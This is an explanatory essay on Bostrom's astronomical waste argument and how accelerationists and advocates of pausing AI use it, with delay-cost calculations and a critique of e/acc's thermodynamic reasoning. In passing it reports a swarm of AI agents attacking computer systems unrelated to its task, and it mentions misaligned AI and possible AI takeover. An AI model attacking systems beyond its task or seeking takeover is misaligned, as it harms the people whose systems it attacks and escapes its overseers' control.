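# Astronomical waste arguments for accelerating or pausing AI

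## What is the astronomical waste argument, and how did it enter the dispute over AI?

The astronomical waste argument in moral philosophy concerns what is lost through delay. It starts from the observation that the universe holds vastly more energy and matter than humanity uses, and that an advanced civilisation could use those resources to create an immense number of worthwhile lives. Until one does, the stars burn their fuel without benefiting anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument and gave it its standard form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper in the journal *Utilitas*. He estimated the size of the loss, then argued that anyone moved by it should care far more about safety than about speed.

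People on both sides of the dispute over how fast to build artificial intelligence now use the argument. Many of them expect advanced AI to make large-scale expansion into space possible, and many also think it could go wrong badly enough to rule that out. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop at least as fast as it does now, can appeal to the size of the loss Bostrom attributes to delay, while those who want to slow down can appeal to his conclusion that reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

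### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom took as his region the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and assumed that it contains about 10^13 stars. A civilisation with very advanced technology could build computers around a star and run them on its light. Bostrom used an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for each star, and a figure of roughly 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. If a computer that runs the right processes has experiences just as a brain does, computing power converts directly into minds:

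10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second

10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds running at once

If each mind lives for a century, the supercluster could hold 10^38 lives per century. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second accounts for about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds to about 10^29.

A late start reduces the number of these lives as well as postponing them, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. A civilisation that begins a second later gets roughly one second less at full size before the fuel runs out.

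Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be conscious, so Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10^10 of them, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. Each second of delay would then mean over 10^13 fewer lives, a few hundred times the number of humans who have ever been born.

Taken alone, these figures suggest that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, has no better cause than developing technology as fast as possible. An inventor or investor who brought the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second would make room for more lives than any charity has ever saved.

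The lives forgone through delay count as a moral loss only if some further assumptions hold. Value has to add up across lives, so that ten good lives are worth ten times as much as one. Someone who cares only about the average quality of life would see no gain in more lives at the same level. A life's value also can't depend on when it is lived. With a discount of just 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 as much as a life today, and lives in distant galaxies would add almost nothing to the total. Finally, the lives have to be worth living. If most of them contained more misery than happiness, delay would be good.

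Bostrom's numbers get their force from the impersonal view, on which possible future lives count as much as present ones, whoever comes to live them. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Nobody is deprived when a life never begins, on this view, so the 10^29 lives per second are not a loss to anyone.

### The reversal

After making the case for speed, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more. An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Such a catastrophe would eliminate all or most of the value of the cosmic future, whereas a late start would lose only a small part of it.

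Bostrom compared delay with existential risk by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people alive now could plausibly cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's value. A small change in the probability of having that future at all matters much more. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, and advised utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their overriding aim.

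The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its encyclopaedia entry *Astronomical waste* gives an example on a more human scale. Failing to use the universe well for a decade might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The absolute number of lives doesn't affect this comparison, because it appears on both sides and cancels.

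Bostrom argued for lowering existential risk, which supports slowing technology only if the slower path is safer. The EA Forum entry adds the premise that new technologies are themselves the source of most existential risk, so speeding them up or slowing them down changes the risk by far more than it changes the waste. Even that premise does not establish that slowing them down would lower the risk. An accelerationist can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and reply that a slowdown would leave the risk unchanged or raise it.

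The reversal is also weaker on a person-affecting view. People alive today would not survive a ten-million-year delay, and some of them might live much longer if medical technology came soon. Bostrom recognized this in 2003 and returned to it in a 2026 paper on the best timing of advanced AI for people who already exist.

### One phrase for two losses

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, as his subtitle, "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", shows. Many later writers use the phrase for the value lost through failure. The EA Forum entry collects examples of this later use. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an astronomical waste. Such an asteroid strike would end the prospect of humanity's descendants using the universe's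 resources, rather than delay it.

To avoid this confusion, the entry adds a second term, astronomical stakes. Astronomical waste, in the strict sense, is the value lost because the universe's resources are put to use later than they could have been. Astronomical stakes are the much larger value lost if a good cosmic future never comes about. Bostrom used the newer term as the title of a 2015 talk in San Francisco, but the confusion persisted even there. In *Nick Bostrom*, a notice for the recording, EA Global (2015) describes the talk as being about the opportunity costs of delayed technological development.

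The distinction between waste and stakes matters a lot in the dispute over AI, because using "astronomical waste" for both can make a short delay sound as bad as extinction. By Bostrom's reckoning, a few years' delay wastes a tiny fraction of the future, whereas the stakes are the entire future. Someone who quotes 10^29 lives per second against a slowdown is talking about waste, while someone who says that AI could deprive humanity of the galaxies is talking about stakes.

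### From moral philosophy to AI strategy

The 2003 paper was about technology in general, and Bostrom applied its argument to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and Bostrom argued that the first such system might be able to determine what happens to the whole accessible universe. He estimated that at least 10^58 human lives could be at stake in total, rather than for each second of delay. He was worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He advised researchers to learn how to control such a system before anyone builds one, so his advice concerned the order in which technologies arrive as much as their overall speed.

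For some years this was mostly a concern of philosophers, a few AI researchers and effective altruists. The opposing camp formed in 2022 with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose members link faster AI progress to growth in energy use and the spread of intelligence into space. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The signatories warned of losing control of civilisation but made no astronomical calculations to support the pause.

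The letter made the pause a standard proposal. A pause deliberately halts the development of more capable AI, while a slowdown only reduces its pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an influential scenario of near-future AI development, presents a similar choice, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending based on roughly the same premises.

During 2026 the case for slowing down gained support inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of companies building the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down to exist, since no company or country wants to do so alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to use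 it.

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He thought that even an extra year or two, if used for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf (2026) noted their support in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but objected to the idea that the industry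 should police itself.

The White House preferred speed. President Trump unveiled a voluntary safety accord at a meeting with technology executives in late September. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The label covers systems already in use and has little to do with superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

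### How near superintelligence is, and what kinds of pause people propose

In 2003 these questions concerned a remote future, but by late 2026 some forecasters were measuring the time until superhuman AI in months. The starkest of these forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It tracks two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather rely on, with no human researchers, than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and comes close to superintelligence. All the forecasters in the group now think that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive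 before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given a chance of under 4% that so large a speed-up would happen by November. An error that large is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and not rely too heavily on the model. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

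Others are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

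With forecasts this short, proposals to stop or slow AI have multiplied, and they differ widely in how much delay they would bring. The mildest are called "pacing". Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing more precisely as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is created within a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, strict enough pacing amounts to a pause.

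Proposals to halt AI development usually include a condition for ending the halt. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least substantial pacing, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover could be possible within six to twelve months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. At a public debate in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier models. The technology founder Max Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*.

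In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei said in December he would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China. The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a pause is unlikely.

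The most extreme proposals are bans with no stated end date. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* lists one such appeal, on all frontier AI. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to outlaw superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for offenders. Amodei objected in a television interview that a complete ban would mean giving up AI's medical breakthroughs for good, according to Long Yue's Chinese report on the interview, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

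A similar objection applies on the cosmic scale. A pause of two or twenty years causes astronomical waste in the strict sense. If a good cosmic future needs superintelligence, a permanent ban would forfeit that future, and that loss would belong with the astronomical stakes.

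## Why do effective accelerationists say that slowing AI forfeits cosmic value?

Effective accelerationists seldom distinguish between pausing AI and giving it up. They see both as resistance to a process of growth that began with the first living things and could carry intelligence across the galaxy. The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before starting Extropic, which designs AI hardware. He announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

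Much of the movement's output is jokes and memes, which Verdon has described as camouflage for serious ideas. Most of the reasoning is in two longer texts. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos and bayeslord, an anonymous co-founder, explained the physics that they think supports the movement. Verdon defended the ideas for almost three hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), shortly after *Forbes* identified him as Beff Jezos.

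### From thermodynamics to AI

The argument starts from a theory about the origin of life. Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work), such as sunlight or food, and give it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy, which he called dissipative adaptation. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places this theory at the core of effective accelerationism (e/acc).

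Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that futures in which matter captures more free energy are exponentially more likely. They treat evolution as a special case, because organisms that copy themselves burn more energy in total. Intelligence helps capture energy on a shorter timescale, since an animal that recognises patterns can find food without waiting for its species to evolve. Companies and states find resources on a larger scale. The two founders also call capitalism a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow.

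Another early e/acc post, which Lex Fridman read out to Verdon, turned this picture into four goals. Humanity should harness more energy, at first through nuclear fission, and adopt policies that favour population and economic growth. It should create artificial general intelligence, which the post describes as the greatest "force multiplier" in history, and it should develop transport between planets and stars. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

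1. Physical law favours systems that capture and dissipate more energy.
2. Intelligence is the best means of capturing energy.
3. Civilisation should therefore keep increasing the energy it uses, first on Earth and then beyond it.
4. AI is the most powerful next step in intelligence.
5. Slowing AI therefore holds back the spread of intelligence and consciousness, or prevents it.

Only the third step contains a "should" that the steps before it have to justify.

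### The Kardashev scale

E/acc measures progress with a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying possible alien civilisations. Kardashev set Type I close to humanity's energy use at the time. Verdon, like many later writers, sets it much higher, at all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The approximate figures are:

| Level | Energy used | Power (watts) | Multiple of present human use |
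| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity today | Mostly fossil fuels | 2 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Type I | All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 9,000 |
| Type II | The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 20 trillion |
| Type III | The output of a whole galaxy | 10^37 | 5 × 10^23 |

If energy use grew by 3% a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 300 years and Type II in about 1,000. Humanity could not reach Type III that soon at any growth rate, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light.

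*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* advocates climbing the scale because most free energy lies outside the solar system. Verdon also thinks that a civilisation must "grow or die", because it has to become more capable to withstand whatever might disrupt it, including hostile aliens.

### Three claims about slowing down

When Fridman asked about unintended harm from AI, Verdon pointed to the opportunity cost of not building it. He said people could either augment themselves with AI and climb the Kardashev scale, or impose a hard cutoff and "leave all the potential upside on the table". He also spoke of a responsibility to the future humans a larger civilisation could support.

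The appeal to those future humans is an astronomical waste argument in the strict sense, because a later start would mean that fewer of them could exist. Like Bostrom's version, it depends on the impersonal view. Verdon did not quantify the loss.

The fork in the road is an argument about astronomical stakes, because a civilisation that takes the hard cutoff never gets the benefits. That larger loss applies to a pause only if restraint tends to become permanent, which e/acc writers try to show. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that trying to hold civilisation in a static equilibrium would end in catastrophic failure. Verdon thinks demands for safety have no natural end, since more surveillance can always make a system that is 99.99% safe even safer. In his "darkest timeline", a government and a few companies control all AI and use it to rule everyone else.

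Effective accelerationists use a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue against central control. As they state it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. They conclude that societies should let many companies and technologies compete. Regulators, they argue, work with simple models of a chaotic system and suppress the variation that adaptation depends on. They also consider hierarchies fragile, because whoever corrupts a few people at the top controls the whole hierarchy. Verdon's example was OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members dismissed the chief executive and, in his view, nearly destroyed the company.

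The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and many people who favour a slowdown share it. Fridman pointed out that either slowing down or speeding up could concentrate power or spread it. The appeal to Fisher is weaker, because fitness in his theorem means reproductive success, and what reproduces best may be bad for everyone else. Adaptation by trial and error also fails if an error kills everyone.

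Fridman put a version of this to Verdon, citing Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that the market selects for AIs that are useful to people, much as people bred wolves into dogs. He also wants whoever deploys an AI system to be liable for the harm it does, so that customers will pay for reliable systems. Market selection and liability could work well for ordinary product failures, as long as humans do the selecting. They give much less protection against a failure that leaves no one to sue, or against an economy in which AI systems make most of the purchases.

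The movement also welcomes non-biological successors. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligent life, and they think consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. He was more reassuring in the interview, where he said he expected most people to augment themselves with AI and live alongside AI that isn't tied to anything biological.

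This claim is about what a good future would contain, not about delay, but it does change the size of any loss. Bostrom's two population estimates for the Virgo Supercluster differ by a factor of 10^15, so counting digital minds raises the estimated number of lives lost to delay by that factor. Even if such minds could matter, it remains an open question whether a future run by AI systems with their own aims would be worth having.

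### Can a physical tendency tell people what to do?

The physics supports less than the movement takes from it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord derive their principle from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. The central result compares a process with the same process run backwards. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(path) ÷ P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

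where Q is the heat that the system gives off along the path and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps to explain why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves.

Comparing two different futures, A and B, takes another term:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = e^((Q_A − Q_B)/kT) × P(reversed A) ÷ P(reversed B)

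The final ratio can be very large or very small. A future that gives off more heat is therefore more likely only if other things are equal, and a civilisation that builds AI quickly differs in many other ways from one that builds it slowly. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a process happens. Petrol can sit in a tank for decades without burning, although burning would release a lot of energy. These equations don't make a faster route to the same future more natural than a slower one. A supporter of the movement says in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that explaining life and consciousness will probably take new physics.

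Even if the universe really does favour civilisations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that we ought to use more. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Evolution favours viruses that spread easily, for example, but that is no reason to stop vaccinating. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appears to make this inference when it says the movement should aim to follow the "will of the universe".

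Verdon replies that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. But an aircraft designer obeys gravity without trying to bring things down, and a civilisation that paused AI for ten years would break no physical law. Verdon also says that his principle is statistical and that optimism about the future makes a good future more likely. That seems right, but it makes the outcome depend partly on human choices. Slowing AI could forfeit value only if growth isn't inevitable, and if growth depends on what people choose, they need a reason to choose it that they can't get from a law of physics.

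He also warns that whoever declines to grow will get left behind. This is advice about winning a competition, and it is weaker if the competitors can agree to slow down together.

In his best answer, he abandons the derivation from thermodynamics and appeals to value judgements. He says the process that produced life and civilisation "is good and we should keep it going", and he speaks of consciousness as precious. A person can share these judgements without accepting any of the thermodynamics. With them as premises, though, the argument comes close to Bostrom's. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes e/acc's vision of the future as nearly identical to that of the effective altruists it opposes. Bostrom's reversal then applies too, because someone who wants consciousness to fill the galaxy should care much more about whether it does so than about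 when it starts.

To resist the reversal, an accelerationist has to hold that slowing AI wouldn't make a good future more likely. Verdon holds this partly because he distrusts estimates of the chance that AI will kill most people. He says that society is too chaotic to predict and that evolution has made people dwell on frightening outcomes. Both points have some merit. But if society is that unpredictable, he also has less reason to be confident that growth will continue if people leave it alone, or that centralised control is the likelier disaster. He supports his fear of centralisation by pointing out that history contains many tyrannies and no AI takeovers. But AI capable of a takeover doesn't exist yet, so history would contain no takeovers however dangerous such AI would be.

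### Does energy use measure value?

Verdon presents energy as a better measure than the one he attributes to effective altruists, pleasure minus suffering. He thinks maximising pleasure could lead people to recommend brain implants that produce it directly, or endless scrolling on TikTok, while civilisation decays. He considers economic output no better, because it depends on a currency whose value changes. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that physical energy is objective and hard to game.

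Energy dissipation is easier to measure than happiness, but it is also easy to game. A country could raise its score by running electric heaters in empty fields. A shell of black rock around the Sun would absorb all its light and give it off again as heat. At the same surface temperature, it would dissipate as much energy as an equally large shell of computers running trillions of happy minds, so a measure based on dissipation alone would give both the same score.

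The Kardashev scale also doesn't measure how efficiently a civilisation uses its energy. If engineers halved the energy needed to run a mind, a Type II civilisation could have twice as many minds and would still be Type II. Bostrom also starts from energy, but he counts lives, and only on the assumption that they are worth living. On the Kardashev scale, a civilisation of miserable people ranks the same as a happy one that uses as much energy.

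An accelerationist can reply that competition would weed out the heaters and the black rock, because a civilisation that wasted energy would lose to one that reinvested it. This is plausible, but such competition favours growth, and a self-copying machine with no experiences could grow very well. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that these "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, because consciousness emerges once intelligence passes a certain scale. They give no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system to compete. The two founders also write of turning free energy into "utility". If utility means whatever promotes growth, the measure is circular. If it means what is good for someone, the measure requires the subjective judgements that Verdon wanted to avoid.

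### Andreessen and the lives of people alive today

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, became a powerful ally of the movement. He once called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) has much in common with e/acc, including faith in markets and hopes for abundant energy and settling other planets.

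His case against slowing AI, however, rests mainly on people who are already alive. He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he concludes that any slowdown would lead to more deaths, and he calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. This argument works on a person-affecting view, so someone who cares nothing about distant galaxies can accept it. Verdon, by contrast, told Fridman that he is "for death" because it makes room for youth and novelty, although he would like people to live longer.

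Two objections apply to Andreessen in particular. First, patients who would benefit from AI medicine would also die if AI killed everyone, so he still has to show that speed doesn't add much to that risk. Second, society might save many lives without faster AI. Mother Jones criticised his view that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", arguing that existing tools could already do much to reduce child mortality and homelessness. That weakens the claim that only acceleration can help, but it doesn't apply to diseases that nobody can yet cure.

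### Kardashev language at SpaceX

In 2026 one of the largest AI developers publicly expressed similar ideas. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February, and Pulse 2.0 (2026) reported its renaming as SpaceXAI in July. When Musk announced the merger, he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and extending the light of consciousness to the stars (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He also proposed a million satellites to serve as orbital data centres, and called them a first step towards a Kardashev II civilisation (quoted in Universe Today).

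Capturing even a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean using over a million times as much energy as civilisation does now, according to the announcement carried in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*. At current rates of energy use, the multiple is closer to 20 million.

SpaceX made a more formal statement in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the summary, SpaceX told investors that AI "accelerates" its mission to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and extend the light of consciousness to the stars. The company therefore justifies its AI work partly by the spread of consciousness.

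The same summary links the Kardashev scale to AI more loosely than e/acc does. In e/acc's argument, AI is a means of capturing more energy. SpaceX expects a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" to reach Type II status eventually, but presents this as a result of expansion in general. When it discusses AI and energy together, it is concerned with how to power AI, because data centres need more electricity than power grids on Earth can easily provide, and it proposes solar power in space as the solution.

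SpaceX also appeals to survival more than to lost time. In its summary, it warns that a species confined to one planet could go extinct as the dinosaurs did. Musk made the same point at Davos in January, comparing humanity to a "tiny candle of consciousness" that could easily go out (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). This is an argument about astronomical stakes, but it supports building rockets more directly than building AI. A settlement on Mars might survive an asteroid strike on Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

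SpaceX also has commercial reasons for its AI programme. AI accounted for about $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion in capital spending it reported for the first quarter of 2026, and its AI business made an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasted the Kardashev language in the company's satellite application with its warnings to investors about the same projects.

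## How much of the cosmic future does a year's delay cost?

Bostrom's 10^29 lives per second add up to about 3 × 10^36 lives a year. To see what share of the future that is, we have to divide it by the number of lives the future could contain. Suppose a civilisation fills the Virgo Supercluster and stays at full size for ten billion years:

3 × 10^36 lives a year × 10^10 years = 3 × 10^46 lives

3 × 10^36 ÷ (3 × 10^46) = 1/10^10

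A year's delay then loses one ten-billionth of the future, the same proportion as a quarter of a second in an eighty-year life. Bostrom's lower estimate, which counts only biological humans, reduces the yearly loss to about 3 × 10^20 lives, but it reduces the total by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change.

The cosmic delay cost, c, is the fraction of the whole future's value that is lost if expansion into space starts a year later. In the simplest case, c is one divided by the length of the future in years. Whether delaying AI by a year would postpone expansion by a full year is a separate question.

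### Christiano's bound

The ten billion years in that calculation were an assumption. In a blog post also called *Astronomical waste*, Paul Christiano (2013) gave a reason to expect a number of about that size. According to the EA Forum entry, he argued that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy its value much faster than one part in ten billion a year.

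If usable resources had decayed at a constant rate of one part in ten billion a year, 37% of them would remain after ten billion years. At one part in a billion, only 1/22,000 would remain, and at one part in a hundred million, practically nothing. The sky is full of galaxies whose stars are still burning, which is evidence against the two faster rates. Fast decay could have started recently, but it would be a strange coincidence if it had started just as humans appeared.

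This is an argument about what to expect before looking at the details, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It also covers only slow natural processes, not how quickly a rival civilisation might take the galaxies.

### Checking the bound against the physics

The expansion of the universe provides a check. Because expansion is accelerating, there are galaxies that nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. It shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume that drops out of reach each year is

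3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. In absolute terms, about 3 galaxies out of some 20 billion slip away each year. Even a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of them out of reach, and a hundred million years about 2%. The loss becomes serious at around a billion years, when it reaches 20%, and after ten billion it is roughly 80%.

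The percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. A slower civilisation reaches far fewer galaxies, but it also loses fewer by waiting.

An older estimate of c is close to Ord's. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. Armstrong has elsewhere put the yearly loss at slightly more than one galaxy, which makes c about one part in four billion. Their count of reachable galaxies differs from Ord's by a factor of nearly five, partly because they counted only bright galaxies.

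Bostrom was writing about the energy wasted as stars burn unused, and that loss may be even smaller. If starlight were the only usable energy, a year's delay would waste one year of each star's remaining life, or about one part in five billion for the Sun. But Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 10^14 of its mass each year. For a civilisation that could harvest energy from black holes in this way, a year of wasted sunlight would be about a trillionth of the available energy, over a hundred times less than the yearly loss to expansion.

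### Why do people in the AI dispute quote different figures?

These fractions have appeared in online arguments about the speed of AI. Matthew Barnett argued that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer AI safety research to accelerating AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that getting AI a year earlier would increase the available cosmic resources by only "1 part in 10 billion". He therefore thought that someone who cares mainly about the long term should look at the indirect effects of speed, and he leaned towards delay because of them. In a different discussion, about how long biological humans could deliberate before settling space, Christiano estimated the loss at about "1/billionth" of value per year.

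The two figures differ by a factor of ten because they imply futures of different lengths. One part in ten billion fits a future of ten billion years, and one part in a billion fits a future of one billion. Christiano presented his figure as a rough estimate and didn't derive it, but it matches Bostrom's estimate that one percentage point of existential risk is worth over ten million years of delay. Dividing 1% by ten million years gives a billionth per year, which is an upper limit because Bostrom's estimate is more than ten million years.

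Confusing a year's delay with a decade's can also cause a tenfold error. The EA Forum entry also gives one billionth, but for a decade's delay, which is one ten-billionth per year. The estimates from cosmic expansion fall between one ten-billionth and one billionth per year, closer to the smaller figure, so a range for c of 10^-10 to 10^-9 covers all of them.

### Should we count lives or fractions?

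In *The precipice* (2020), Ord considered whether the receding galaxies call for a "grand strategy of haste". He thought not, because what matters is the fraction of galaxies lost to delay rather than the number.

Most alternatives to speed also affect the whole future. If V is the value of a good cosmic future and c is the fraction of it lost to a year's delay, the delay loses c × V, while lowering existential risk by p gains p × V. V cancels when the two are compared, so only c and p matter. V also cancels if the alternative is to improve the quality of the future. Ord estimates that a year's wait would make up for the loss if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

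Faster ships would also offset a delay. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) calculated that on a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, travelling about one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year late.

Counting lives gives the same answer if we do it for both the delay and the reduction in risk. A year's delay loses 3 × 10^36 lives. A one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk saves a millionth of 3 × 10^46 lives in expectation, which is 3 × 10^40, or ten thousand times as many. The reduction can seem negligible if we describe the delay in lives and the risk as a percentage.

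The absolute number does matter when the alternative has no effect on the cosmic future. Suppose someone could either save a billion people now or bring expansion forward by one second, and neither choice changed anything else in the long run. On the impersonal view, with value adding up across lives, bringing expansion forward is worth 10^29 lives and is therefore far better. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the moral premises. This comparison has less bearing on whether to pause AI, because the main worries on both sides, such as losing control of AI or handing power to a tyrant, concern the whole future.

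Barnett objected to the comparison on different grounds. He said that Greenblatt was comparing a short-term effect of acceleration with hoped-for long-term effects of safety work, when acceleration could have long-term effects too. He suggested, for example, that faster AI might lead to a larger population living on lower incomes, which a total utilitarian could prefer. He considered the long-term effects of both policies so speculative that he would rather judge the policies by their near-term effects.

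He is right that both policies should be judged over the same period. But c and Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives per second measure only the value of starting earlier. An accelerationist who relies on the lasting effects of faster AI needs separate evidence for those effects, because the size of the astronomical waste is not evidence for them.

### What would make a year more expensive?

A deadline would make c much higher. If everything valuable had to happen within the next million years, c would be about one in a million, at least a thousand times the figures above. A short future has this effect only if the opportunities themselves run out soon. If a civilisation would last a million years whenever it began, a later start would shift those years without reducing their number.

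There is no obvious physical deadline of that kind. Groups of galaxies will eventually lose all contact with one another, which would end any project that needed several of them, but Ord calculates that this will take about 150 billion years.

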